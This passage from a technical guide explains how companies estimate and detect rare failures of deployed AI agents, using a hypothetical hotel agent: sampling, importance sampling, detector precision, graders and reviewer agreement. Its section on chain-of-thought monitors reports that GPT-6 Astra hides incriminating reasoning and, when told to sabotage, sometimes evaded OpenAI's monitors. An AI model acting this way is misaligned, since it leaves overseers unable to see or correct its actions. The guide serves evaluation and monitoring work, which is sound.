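A company can therefore mistake a change in its traffic for a change in its agent. Suppose a storm closes an airport and refund conversations rise from 5% to 12% of the hotel's traffic. If the agent still fails in 3.6% of refund conversations and 0.02% of the others, the overall failure rate rises from 0.2% to about 0.45%, although the agent has not changed. If the company had released a new version that Monday, it would blame the new version. With stratified data, the team can avoid this mistake by applying the failure rate measured in each group to the ordinary mix of conversations. The result would be 0.2%, so the team would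 know that only the mix had changed. This adjustment wouldn't correct for the storm also making refund conversations harder to handle, but the team could see that as a higher failure rate within the refund group.

For a forecast, the company must choose between a long window and a recent one. A long window covers more situations and depends less on the season, but recent conversations are probably more like future ones. OpenAI chose longer windows. Its GPT-5.4 forecast used conversations with GPT-5.2 from 11 December to 31 January, and the production sample used to check it began 40 days later, on 12 March. Williams and colleagues now think that the most recent traffic may have been the better choice, but they haven't shown this with a direct comparison, and prompt updates during the deployments make the evidence hard to interpret.

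The choice of conversations doesn't seem to have caused their worst errors. The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecast was a factor of 21, and they estimate that a perfect test environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. A customer-service agent might be more sensitive to timing than ChatGPT, because a new refund policy or a broken booking system can affect a large share of its traffic overnight.

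As a compromise, the hotel could treat each period as a stratum. It could draw most of its sample from the past two weeks and a smaller part from the same season last year, and weight the two to match the mix it expects after release. To compare two versions, it should use conversations from the same period for both.

### Failures too rare for any feasible sample

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about 10%. The hotel's agent, for example, reads out another guest's card number once in two million conversations. A uniform sample would need about six million conversations, more than a year of the hotel's traffic, to have a 95% chance of containing a case.

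The company doesn't need to sample for this failure, because a simple program can search every reply for card numbers. The choice of sample matters when only a person or an expensive grader can recognize a failure, or when the company wants to estimate the failure rate of a candidate that has no traffic yet.

One remedy is to concentrate on conversations where the failure can happen. Suppose the card number can leak only when a lookup returns two guests' bookings, as it does in 2% of conversations. The leak rate among those conversations is then one in 40,000, and 120,000 trials would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. The company has only 2,000 such conversations a week, but it can run the candidate 60 times on each. Repeated runs vary the agent's answers but not the guests' situations, so they won't reveal a leak that also requires some circumstance missing from all 2,000 conversations.

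Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future versions of their method, in which they would skew the sample toward likely failures and then correct for the skew. The correction generalizes the weights in the hotel example. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the identity behind it. If $p(x)$ is the probability of case $x$ in the real distribution, $q(x)$ is its probability in the skewed one, and $f(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

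$$\Pr_p[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\right].$$

Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose a failure happens on average once in 10,000 trials under $p$ and once in ten under $q$. Each occurrence under $q$ then counts as one-thousandth of a failure. If it occurs 50 times in 500 trials, those count as 0.05 failures, so the estimated rate under $p$ is one in 10,000.

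Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this to a model's answers to a fixed question. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, collect answers from the altered model, and reweight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from plain repeated sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They needed only 500 answers to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

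Their experiments also show that testing one answer per question can make a model look safer than it is. They put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model gave its single most likely answer to each question, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

The estimates depended heavily on how a question was worded. For one question, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4, another open model, from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Plain sampling couldn't have confirmed the lower figure, since the comparison used only 10,000 answers per question. But the difference is so large that a precise estimate for one wording is little help in predicting how a model will answer a customer who phrases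 the request differently. To estimate prevalence, a company would also need a representative set of questions, which Angell and colleagues leave for future work. They tested only single questions and answers, whereas a forbidden refund promise might come at the end of a long exchange.

Two later papers reduce the work in other ways. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses the changes that safety training made to a model to find a direction in which failures become more common. It measures failures there and extrapolates back to the trained model. With up to about 1,000 labeled answers and an unlabeled scan that takes little compute, it estimated rates down to about one in 100,000, where direct sampling can need hundreds of thousands of labeled answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language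 Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged. As the model writes many answers, the method repeatedly shifts effort toward the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal representations.

All of these methods need to produce examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate its probability without examples, by fitting a probability distribution to a model's internal values and extending it into the region where the failure would occur. They tested this extrapolation and importance sampling on language models of one to four layers, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies a weakness in their main extrapolation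 method, which splits the internal values into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, which can bias the estimate.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across questions instead. They estimate each question's probability of producing the unwanted behavior, take the ten highest values, and fit a line to predict how high the maximum will rise as the number of questions grows. Using 100 to 1,000 questions about dangerous substances, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. This is accurate enough to warn a company that a problem is likely to appear at scale, but a tenfold error is large for a release decision. The forecasts also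 assume that future questions resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues suggest using the method in monitoring, with the forecast updated as new conversations arrive.

Most of these techniques require access to a model's weights or internal values, or at least to the probabilities it gives to possible words. A hotel that rents its model may have none of these. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that only requires sending prompts and reading the replies. To study excessively long answers, for example, they keep the prompts that drew the longest replies, generate variations that draw replies at least as long, and repeat. If each round keeps the longest tenth, three rounds reach the longest thousandth. They estimated probabilities for two behaviors, overlong and repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations.

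But their prompts are strings of word fragments, generated with the help of another model, that nobody would expect a hotel guest to write. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment. The hotel could use them to learn which of two models is more prone to overlong output. To find out how often the agent leaks a card number when a lookup returns two bookings, it would have to recreate that situation and run it many thousands of times.

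## Flagging transcripts for review

A simple program can search all of the hotel agent's replies for card numbers, but it can't tell a forbidden refund promise from a permitted one. The detector the company needs for finding forbidden promises will make mistakes, and many of the 500 transcripts its reviewers read each week will have been flagged wrongly.

### Precision, recall and hours of reading

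A detector's precision is the share of its flags that turn out to be real failures. Its recall is the share of all real failures that it flags. Suppose the hotel's detector catches 80% of the week's 200 forbidden promises and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,800 conversations:

| | Forbidden promise | No forbidden promise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 1,996 | 2,156 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 97,804 | 97,844 |

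Its recall is 80%, and 160 of its 2,156 flags are correct, a precision of 7.4%. At three minutes per transcript, the reviewers would need about 108 hours to read all the flagged transcripts, but they read only 500 a week, which takes 25 hours.

Precision is this low because good conversations outnumber failures by about 500 to one. With recall $r$, a false-alarm rate $f$ among good conversations, and prevalence $p$,

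$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

The same detector would have 98% precision on a test set where half the conversations are failures. A published precision therefore means little to a company that doesn't know how common failures were in the test data.

Using the detector is still much better than sampling at random. If the reviewers read 500 randomly chosen flags, they would find about 37 forbidden promises, compared with one in a uniform sample of 500 conversations. Many detectors give each transcript a score, so the team can flag only the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a stricter cut-off catches half of the failures and wrongly flags 0.3% of the good conversations. The reviewers would then have 399 flags, 100 of them real, and could read them all in 20 hours. This cut-off would suit a team that wants a few dozen examples to build tests from, but because it misses half of the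 failures, it wouldn't suit a team that has to contact every misled guest.

### Complaints and ratings

A thumbs-down button is the cheapest way to flag transcripts, but few users press it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an earlier finding that only 1–3% of users rate replies. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found 65 presses of the dislike button in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese chat assistant.

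It is also hard to tell from a rating what went wrong. When Shukla and colleagues analyzed 495 thumbs-down ratings of NVIDIA's assistant, they traced 26 to questions sent to the wrong specialist component. For example, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. They estimated by extrapolation that faulty rewording of the question caused about 16 more. The other 453, or 91.5%, fell into neither category.

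Written complaints contain more information, although many express a personal wish. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. They had a language model judge which critical comments in real conversations would apply to anyone asking the same question, and it judged that 47.9% would. A person who checked 165 of these judgments agreed with 86.1% of them.

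Their main experiment suggests that users notice problems a grader may miss. They had a model rewrite faulty answers twice, once with the user's comment and once without it, and selected the cases where only the rewrite made with the comment fixed the problem. A second model then compared the two rewrites. In real conversations, it preferred the corrected one in only 34% of cases when a large model wrote them, and in 54% when a small one did.

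Those two figures are weak evidence, because a language model also decided which rewrites had fixed the problem, and on real conversations its decisions agreed with a person's only slightly more often than chance. Answers in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had planted an error provide better evidence, because agreement between the model and people was high there. On those answers, the second model preferred the corrected version in 54.6% of cases when the large model did the rewriting and 80.9% when the small one did. The experiment tested a choice between two answers, so it doesn't measure how often a grader would overlook a bad transcript. But it gives the hotel a reason to read written complaints even when its grader found nothing wrong.

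Complaints are a poor way to find promises the agent was not allowed to make, because a guest usually complains only when the promised money fails to arrive. The complaint then flags that later conversation, in which the agent may have done nothing wrong, instead of the one in which it made the promise.

### Rules over behavior

Users' behavior reveals more than their ratings. In the same 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues counted 10,337 cases of users repeating a request and 4,773 of users rephrasing one. They also flagged "skimming", when the user's next message came within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the reply (15 seconds for a 100-character reply). They set these limits by looking at quick follow-ups that came just before a dislike, and had a language model check the matches.

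Users often correct an agent or rephrase a request even when little is wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports on 109 conversations in which annotators marked every user message that contained feedback on the agent's answers. Late in the longer conversations, more than half of user messages contained feedback. A rule that flagged every correction or rephrasing would therefore flag most long conversations.

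Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, tested a set of behavioral rules as a way of choosing transcripts for review. The three work at DigitalOcean, a cloud-computing company. They sort the behavior into seven signals in three groups:

| Group | Signal | What triggers it | Invented hotel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Misalignment | The user rephrases, corrects the agent or restates a condition | "No, I said the 12th" |
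| Interaction | Stagnation | The agent repeats itself, or the conversation runs much longer than usual | The agent sends the cancellation terms three times |
| Interaction | Disengagement | The user asks for a person, reacts angrily or leaves | "Let me talk to someone" |
| Interaction | Satisfaction | The user gives thanks or confirms success | "Great, that worked" |
| Execution | Failure | A tool call returns nothing useful or changes nothing | A booking search comes back empty |
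| Execution | Loop | The agent repeats a call, varies it step by step or cycles through several tools | The agent looks up one booking five times |
| Environment | Exhaustion | An outside limit or fault stops the work | The booking system is down |

A program computes all of these signals without calling a language model. It matches phrases in the user's messages, allowing for typos, measures how similar nearby messages are, and searches the tool calls for repeated patterns. This costs little enough for a company to run it on every conversation. The program combines the interaction and execution signals into one score for ranking transcripts. Chen and colleagues left out exhaustion because reviewers can learn little from an outage about the quality of the agent's decisions. They included satisfaction so that reviewers would also see examples of good work.

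For the test, they used published transcripts from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a fictional shop and airline. They chose 100 transcripts at random, 100 with at least ten user messages, and 100 using their signals. Three expert annotators labeled all 300 in shuffled order, without knowing how each had been chosen. A transcript counted as informative if most of the annotators judged that it gave a developer enough evidence for at least one plausible idea about how to improve the agent.

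Annotators judged 82% of the signal-selected transcripts informative, compared with 74% of those selected for their high message count and 54% of those selected at random. The signals' advantage over random selection is very unlikely to be chance, but their advantage over message count could well be, since a gap at least that large would appear about 23% of the time if the two methods were equally good. On average, a reviewer would read 1.22 transcripts to find an informative one using the signals, 1.35 using message count and 1.85 using random selection.

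"Informative" doesn't mean "failed", and a breakdown by τ-bench's own pass mark shows how much this matters:

| How the 100 were chosen | Failed the task | Failed and informative | Passed and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 37 | 28 | 26 |
| Ten or more user messages | 70 | 59 | 15 |
| Signals | 52 | 50 | 32 |

The message count found more failed tasks than the signals did (70 against 52), but the signals were more useful for finding tasks that the agent completed badly. Of the 82 informative transcripts, 32 had passed the benchmark, but annotators classed only two of the 82 as examples of success. At least 30 of the passing transcripts therefore showed a problem that the benchmark's scoring had missed, such as a breach of policy or wasteful use of tools.

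These percentages won't carry over to live traffic. More than a third of the randomly chosen transcripts had failed, compared with one in 500 at the hotel, and Chen and colleagues note that simulated customers may give up or say thank you less often than real ones. The annotators also differed over what counted as informative, with individual rates from 57% to 74%. The study does support the conclusion that rules that need little computation can improve on random choice when a team is looking for things to fix.

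Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can't detect a false statement in a fluent conversation. If the misled hotel guest triggers any signal, it will probably be satisfaction. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from the τ-bench shop. A customer wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the rest of a pending order. The agent wrongly believed it could cancel a single item, asked for confirmation and canceled the whole order. The tool worked as designed and returned no error. In the paper's tests on failed transcripts, rules that searched tool results and other step outputs for warnings and errors caught 56.8% of failures in one set and 31.0% in the shop set.

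Chen and colleagues suggest combining signals with checks specific to the business. The hotel could use its booking records to find which guests qualify for a refund, then flag every conversation in which the agent mentions a refund to a guest who doesn't. This rule would catch the conversation in which the agent misread the guest's booking date. It would also flag every correct refusal that mentions a refund, so a person or model would still have to read the flagged conversations.

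### Graders that read the whole transcript

A grader can check the full transcript against the refund policy to see whether the agent promised money that the guest wasn't owed. Recent figures suggest that a company of the hotel's size could afford to run a language model over every transcript, which Chen and colleagues earlier considered too expensive. Phan and colleagues at Huawei graded 73 long transcripts with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for $0.42 at June 2026 prices. At that rate, grading the hotel's 100,000 weekly conversations would cost about $570, and the hotel's conversations are probably shorter, which would lower the cost.

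Accuracy is the bigger difficulty. Hong and colleagues asked 26 language models to distinguish 1,000 replies that had drawn negative reactions from users from 1,000 that had drawn positive ones. All 26 rated replies too favorably. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall accuracy, at 75.3%, but it recognized only 61.5% of the bad replies. GPT-5.2 recognized 65.1% of them but wrongly flagged more good ones. DeepSeek V3 recognized 11.6%. A grader that Hong and colleagues trained on such reactions reached 72.4%, while wrongly flagging 17.9% of the good replies.

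Displeasure is harder to define than a forbidden promise, and the chat assistant in the study wasn't a customer-service agent. A grader with a narrow question and a written policy should do better. But a false-alarm rate that looks tolerable on a balanced test can produce an overwhelming number of false flags in production. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly marked 10.9% of the good replies as bad. At the hotel, the same error rate would produce almost 10,900 false flags a week.

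Length causes further trouble. A transcript can contain a search result of many thousands of characters, which costs money to grade and can distract the grader from the line that matters, while cutting the transcript off at a fixed point may remove the cause of the failure. LiteTrajEval, the system that Phan and colleagues built, compresses each transcript to at most 50,000 characters and then calls a grader once. It works as follows:

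1. Before any grading, a language model studies the outputs of past tool calls and other steps and writes rules for recognizing warnings and errors. This takes only a few calls for each type of agent.
2. For each new transcript, a program applies these rules and marks every step as "ok", "warning" or "error". A step that matches no rule counts as "ok".
3. The program rewrites bulky tool results in a more compact format and replaces text that has already appeared with a short reference.
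4. If the transcript is still too long, the program shortens the longest "ok" outputs first, then the warnings and finally the errors. Within each output it keeps the passages most relevant to the task and drops those that repeat one another.
5. The grader reads the result and reports which steps went wrong, why, and in what category.

In the fourth step, an output of length $\ell_i$ with status $s_i$ receives a length $c_i$ such that

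$$\min(\ell_i, M_{s_i}) \le c_i \le \ell_i, \qquad \sum_i c_i \le B,$$

where $B$ is the space left after the task and the final answer, and $M$ is a guaranteed minimum that is smallest for "ok" and largest for "error". If these minimums still don't fit, the program simply cuts the text off.

This would work well for a hotel transcript in which a room search returned 60,000 characters and the booking lookup returned 300, because the program would shorten the search result and leave the booking date intact. It would work less well if the important fact were in the middle of the long result. When a failure produces no error message, the evidence is in steps marked "ok", and the program cuts text from those steps first.

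Phan and colleagues tested LiteTrajEval on 44 failed transcripts from Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent system, and 29 from the τ-bench shop. People had marked where each failure occurred. With GPT-5-mini as the grader, LiteTrajEval flagged 97.7% of the first set and 89.6% of the second. AgentRx, an earlier system that makes several model calls per transcript, flagged 97.7% and 86.2% with the same model and cost about six times as much. Some of the shop failures that LiteTrajEval missed began when the customer gave wrong information or never confirmed an action.

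In the transcripts where it found a failure, LiteTrajEval came within three steps of 83.1% and 82.1% of the marked failures, compared with 45.4% and 59.2% for AgentRx. Part of LiteTrajEval's lead may come from naming more steps, because this measure doesn't penalize extra guesses. In the garden-hose case, LiteTrajEval named three steps and AgentRx named one.

All 73 transcripts were failures, so the test measured recall but could not measure false alarms. A grader that reported a failure in every transcript would have scored 100%. Huawei now uses the system on an internal agent that investigates cloud outages and produces hundreds of transcripts a day. Phan and colleagues have no production labels showing which steps went wrong. They report only that the steps the system flagged looked plausible on inspection and stayed largely the same when they changed the grader. The hotel could rely on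 their figures for cost and length, but it would have to measure precision itself.

### Clusters and outliers

The detectors described so far depend on someone deciding in advance what a bad conversation looks like, but clustering depends less on this. A program turns each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content, groups transcripts with similar numbers, and gives reviewers a few from each group. Clustering can reveal a subject that nobody expected, such as fifty guests asking about a promotion that the agent has no information about. Husain and Shankar warn that the result depends on which features the team chooses and how it forms the groups.

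Clustering by subject wouldn't isolate the forbidden promises, because the 180 in refund conversations would be grouped with 4,820 correct refund conversations that use much the same wording. Clustering is more useful for covering varied situations. OpenAI used it this way when building cybersecurity tests partly from de-identified production data, according to the GPT-5.5 system card. Classifier flags and clustering were among the methods it used to pick difficult or ambiguous examples. OpenAI cautions that these tests don't represent normal traffic.

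Anomaly detection looks for transcripts that differ from the rest. The simplest version flags extreme values, such as a very slow reply or forty tool calls, but Husain and Shankar note that these may have nothing to do with quality. *TRACER* (2026), a method from the University of Illinois at Chicago and the bank Capital One, scores the whole conversation by combining how improbable the text was, how much of it was repeated, and how badly the tool use fitted the conversation. The score gives most weight to the worst moments, because one wrong step can ruin an otherwise normal conversation.

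On τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, this method improved AUROC by up to 37.1% over earlier methods. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. A hotel that rents its model may not have access to the word probabilities needed to calculate this score. Anomaly detection is also poor at catching frequent failures. If the agent misread the booking date of every guest who booked on the second of the month, those conversations would look ordinary.

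### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Some monitors also read the chain of thought, which may show whether an agent knew its statement was false. In the misled hotel guest's transcript, the agent might have thought "booked on 3 February, so cancellation is free". A monitor that looked only for deception would miss this error, because the agent believed what it told the guest. Comparing the thought with the booking record could reveal that the agent had misread the date.

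OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September, reports that the company monitors full transcripts, including the chain of thought, throughout its internal use of Astra and similar models. OpenAI has added a parallel system, which it says uses significant computing power, for all external use of Astra that involves tools.

OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the tasks were simulated, these flags don't show how many alerts the live system produces. Fewer flags could mean that the model misbehaves less or that the monitor catches less of its misbehavior. If a monitor's recall fell from 80% to 40% while behavior stayed the same, its correct flags would also halve.

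OpenAI's other findings support this concern. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to commit certain acts of sabotage and avoid detection, it sometimes evaded the internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that its other evaluations found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Better behavior therefore probably explains part of the drop. To find out how much, someone would have to review unflagged transcripts from both models.

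### Two detectors in sequence

The hotel's first detector left its reviewers with 108 hours of reading. Suppose the company has a grader read the 2,156 flagged transcripts before any person does. The grader confirms 90% of the real failures and wrongly confirms 5% of the good conversations, error rates that the team would have to measure against human labels. The reviewers then receive 244 flags, of which 144 are real:

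| Arrangement | Transcripts the grader reads | Flags for reviewers | Real failures among them | Precision | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 0 | 2,156 | 160 | 7.4% | 108 |
| Grader alone | 100,000 | 5,170 | 180 | 3.5% | 259 |
| First detector, then grader | 2,156 | 244 | 144 | 59% | 12 |

Recall falls from 80% to 72% because the grader dismisses 16 real failures, and the 40 that the first detector missed never reach it. In return, the reviewers can read every flag in about half their time.

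Used alone, the grader would catch more failures than the first detector but raise too many false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would wrongly flag about 100 of 1,996 good conversations, but 4,990 of 99,800. At the cost per transcript that Phan and colleagues measured, using both stages would also cut the weekly grading bill from about $570 to $12, though the reviewers' time saved is worth far more.

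The calculation is probably optimistic, because the first detector's false alarms may confuse the grader as well. They are conversations that resemble forbidden promises, such as a heated argument that ends in a correct refusal. If the grader wrongly confirmed 20% of them instead of 5%, the reviewers would get 543 flags with a precision of 27%, and reviewing them would take about 27 hours. The company should measure the grader's error rate on transcripts that the first detector has already flagged, because a rate measured on ordinary conversations may be too low.

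A first stage can also select content by subject. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI runs a fast classifier that decides whether content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines which kind of threat the reply involves, if any, and blocks high-risk replies, which makes the system a guardrail. When an account reaches a set risk threshold, OpenAI may also send it to a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a person.

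A hotel that sent only refund conversations to its grader would cut the grader's work by 95%, but it would miss the 20 forbidden promises made in other conversations, and no later stage could recover them.

### Failures that no detector was built to find

The main objection to this process is that detectors find only the failures their builders had in mind. At the hotel, the danger grows each time the team repeats the process. The team builds a detector for forbidden promises, turns the flagged failures into tests, and releases a version that makes fewer such promises. The number of flags falls, and the company concludes that its agent has improved. Meanwhile, the agent may have started wrongly telling guests that breakfast is included, an error that no detector flags.

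The usual reply is to reserve part of every review batch for random transcripts. Husain and Shankar also advise teams to start with exploratory methods, such as random selection and clustering, and to rely more on targeted signals as they learn what goes wrong. The two-stage arrangement leaves the hotel's reviewers enough time, after reading 244 flags, to read about 250 conversations drawn at random from the whole week's traffic.

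Those 250 readings are much better at catching common failures than rare ones. If 2% of guests receive false information about breakfast, the first week's reserve will almost certainly include a case. But the two stages together miss 56 of the week's 200 forbidden promises, and one of those 56 would turn up in the reserve only about once in seven weeks. Over a year, the reviewers would read 13,000 random transcripts, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of any failure that affects one conversation in about 4,300.

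The reserve also lets the company estimate recall on real traffic, which it can't do from the flagged transcripts alone. But a year's reserve would contain only about 26 forbidden promises. If the detectors had flagged 19 of them, their true recall could be anywhere from a little over 50% to almost 90%. The team can get a quicker estimate by running the detectors on known failures, but this measures recall only for the kinds of failure it has found.

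Random reading therefore answers the objection well for frequent failures, but it is slow to find rare ones. For those, the company does better to combine detectors with different weaknesses, such as written complaints, a grader, and a comparison of refund promises with booking records. Each added detector also raises false alarms, which take reading time away from the reserve.

The reserve works only if reviewers read the random transcripts as carefully as the flagged ones. A reviewer who knows that a transcript was chosen at random has little reason to expect a problem in it. The hotel can shuffle the two groups together and hide which is which, as Chen and colleagues did with their annotators. It can also have reviewers note anything that went wrong for the guest before they answer the question about refunds, since someone who checks only for a forbidden promise may miss the mistake about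 breakfast.

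## How reviewers turn flags into defined failures

With two detectors in sequence, the hotel's reviewers receive 244 flagged transcripts a week, 144 of which actually contain a forbidden promise. Before an engineer can know what to fix, a reviewer has to decide whether the agent failed, where the conversation went wrong, what caused the failure, and which other failures it resembles.

The annotators for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) first checked whether the evidence described a genuine failure. In *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)*, an account of the delivery company's ordering agent, Xu, Flores and Jain (2026) say that "a real share" of flagged failures are faults in the evaluation system, usually a grader's false alarm or a gap in the recorded trace.

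### Finding where it went wrong

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, recommend that beginners note the first failure they see in a transcript, because early errors can cause later ones. In the refund dispute, the agent misread "02/03/2026" as 3 February, applied the wrong cancellation terms and promised a refund. An engineer who looked only at the promise might make the agent stricter about refunds, but the agent would still misread dates.

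An agent's first error doesn't always cause the task to fail, since the agent may look up the wrong guest, notice and start again. The annotators for *AgentRx* (2026) therefore marked every failure, including those the agent recovered from, and identified the cause from the first one it didn't recover from.

Reviewers also need to agree on which step to mark as the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the earliest step that led toward the failure from the decisive step, which would have prevented the failure if corrected. If the hotel's prompt tells the agent to confirm the booking date before promising money, one reviewer may mark the misread date and another the skipped check. Both choices are reasonable, so the team should pick one rule and write it down.

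Even a careful reader may pick the wrong step. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares readers' judgments with the agent's chance of success at successive points in a run. A person with a software-engineering background read 30 failed runs and marked a mistake in 23. Only two of the marks fell where the agent's chance of success dropped sharply, and ten came after the agent could no longer recover. These results come from one reader, and customer-service conversations may be easier to follow, but a marked step is still best treated as a hypothesis. The team can test it by correcting that step and running the agent again from there.

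### Assigning a cause

The same forbidden promise can have quite different causes:

| Cause | What the reviewer would find | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The tool returned "2 March 2026" and the agent still wrote 3 February | Another model, or more training |
| Prompt | An instruction says that dates put the month first | Correct the instruction |
| Policy text | The terms don't say whether 1 March itself is before the cut-off | Rewrite the terms |
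| Retrieved document | The search returned last year's terms | Repair the search |
| Tool | The booking lookup returned an ambiguous date | Change the date format |
| User's own error | The guest gave someone else's booking number | Have the agent check the name |

In the actual dispute, the tool returned an ambiguous date, the prompt didn't explain the format, and the model guessed. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) offers a workable rule for such cases. Each failure gets a primary label for the earliest mistake that the evidence supports as its cause, and secondary labels for other problems that have their own evidence. Here the primary label would be the tool and the secondary label the prompt.

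People agree less about the cause of a failure than about its symptom. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, agreement between human annotators was 0.79 for the symptom and 0.65 for the cause. Language models also often disagree about causes. For *ReCast* (2026), three models each picked the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All three picked the same step in 766 runs, and 384 runs needed manual review.

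The hotel should therefore record what the agent did in one field and the suspected cause in another. That way, the count of forbidden promises stays the same when an engineer changes her mind about the cause. *Error analysis to find failure modes* (2025) goes further and leaves the cause out of the first reading.

### A promise that last week's policy allowed

Suppose the hotel used to refund any guest whose flight was cancelled, but stopped on Monday 15 June. On Thursday a reviewer opens a transcript in which the agent promises such a refund.

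| When the agent made the promise | Terms the agent had | Verdict | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 13 June | Old | Correct | None |
| Tuesday 16 June | New | Failure | Model or prompt |
| Tuesday 16 June | Old, because the search index was out of date | Failure | Retrieved document |
| Tuesday 16 June, to a guest whose booking keeps the old terms | Either | Correct | None |

Reviewers are most likely to disagree about the third row. One will say that the agent followed its instructions, and another that it made the guest a promise the hotel won't want to keep. Both are right, and the separate fields can hold both answers. The case counts toward the prevalence of forbidden promises, but it isn't evidence that the model ignores policy. The fault was in the search, so a test that gave the candidate the new terms directly would miss it.

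The team could define a forbidden promise as "The agent tells a guest they will receive money that the booking terms in force at the time of the message do not allow." Saturday's label stays correct under this definition. But if the team had saved Saturday's conversation as an example of a refund the agent should grant, and now ran it with the new terms, the pass criterion would be wrong. Each test therefore needs a note of the policy version it assumes.

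### Writing failure categories

In Husain and Shankar's method, a person who knows the business reads at least 30 transcripts and writes free-form notes on what went wrong, then groups similar notes into categories and counts them. The reviewer keeps reading until new transcripts stop adding or changing categories, with about 100 varied transcripts as a guide. This finds the common failures, but even if all 100 were a random sample, a failure absent from them could still affect about 3% of conversations.

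Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, show what can happen when the categories don't come from the transcripts. They studied an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. Its grader could score only three things: understanding the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization. In 220 test conversations, the grader wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. Of these, 114 described faults in the cart or in order confirmation, and the grader scored 113 of those as brand voice problems. None of the notes blocked anything, because the release check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

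Anyone reading the scores would have worked on the agent's tone. The test conversations were deliberately weighted toward difficult orders, so the proportions won't carry over to real customers. But any grader can misfile failures that have no category.

At DoorDash, each criterion is a yes-or-no question with an eligibility step, in which the grader first decides whether the criterion applies. The hotel's entry for forbidden promises might read:

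- **Applies when** the agent says anything about money going to the guest.
- **Counts:** "You'll have it back within five days", when the terms allow no refund.
- **Doesn't count:** "I'll ask whether they can make an exception."
- **Nearest neighbor:** if the agent misstates the terms but promises nothing, use "wrong policy information".

The list also needs a catch-all category. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* used one to discourage speculative labels and reveal new patterns, and reviewed its contents when revising the categories.

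### Measuring agreement

To find out whether a definition works, two reviewers label the same transcripts without seeing each other's answers. The share on which they agree can mislead when failures are rare, because two people who hardly ever report a failure will agree most of the time anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

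Two annotators in the coffee study labeled 80 conversations and agreed on 72, or 90%. One reported 15 defective conversations and the other reported nine, and they had eight of these conversations in common. At those rates, chance alone would produce 74% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.61. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had found a real defect that the other missed. Low agreement may therefore mean that reviewers overlook defects, which a better definition won't fix.

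Two reviewers at the hotel could each report two failures in 1,000 random conversations, choose entirely different ones, and still agree on 99.6% of the conversations, though kappa would be about zero. The hotel should measure agreement on a set of conversations with many failures and near misses.

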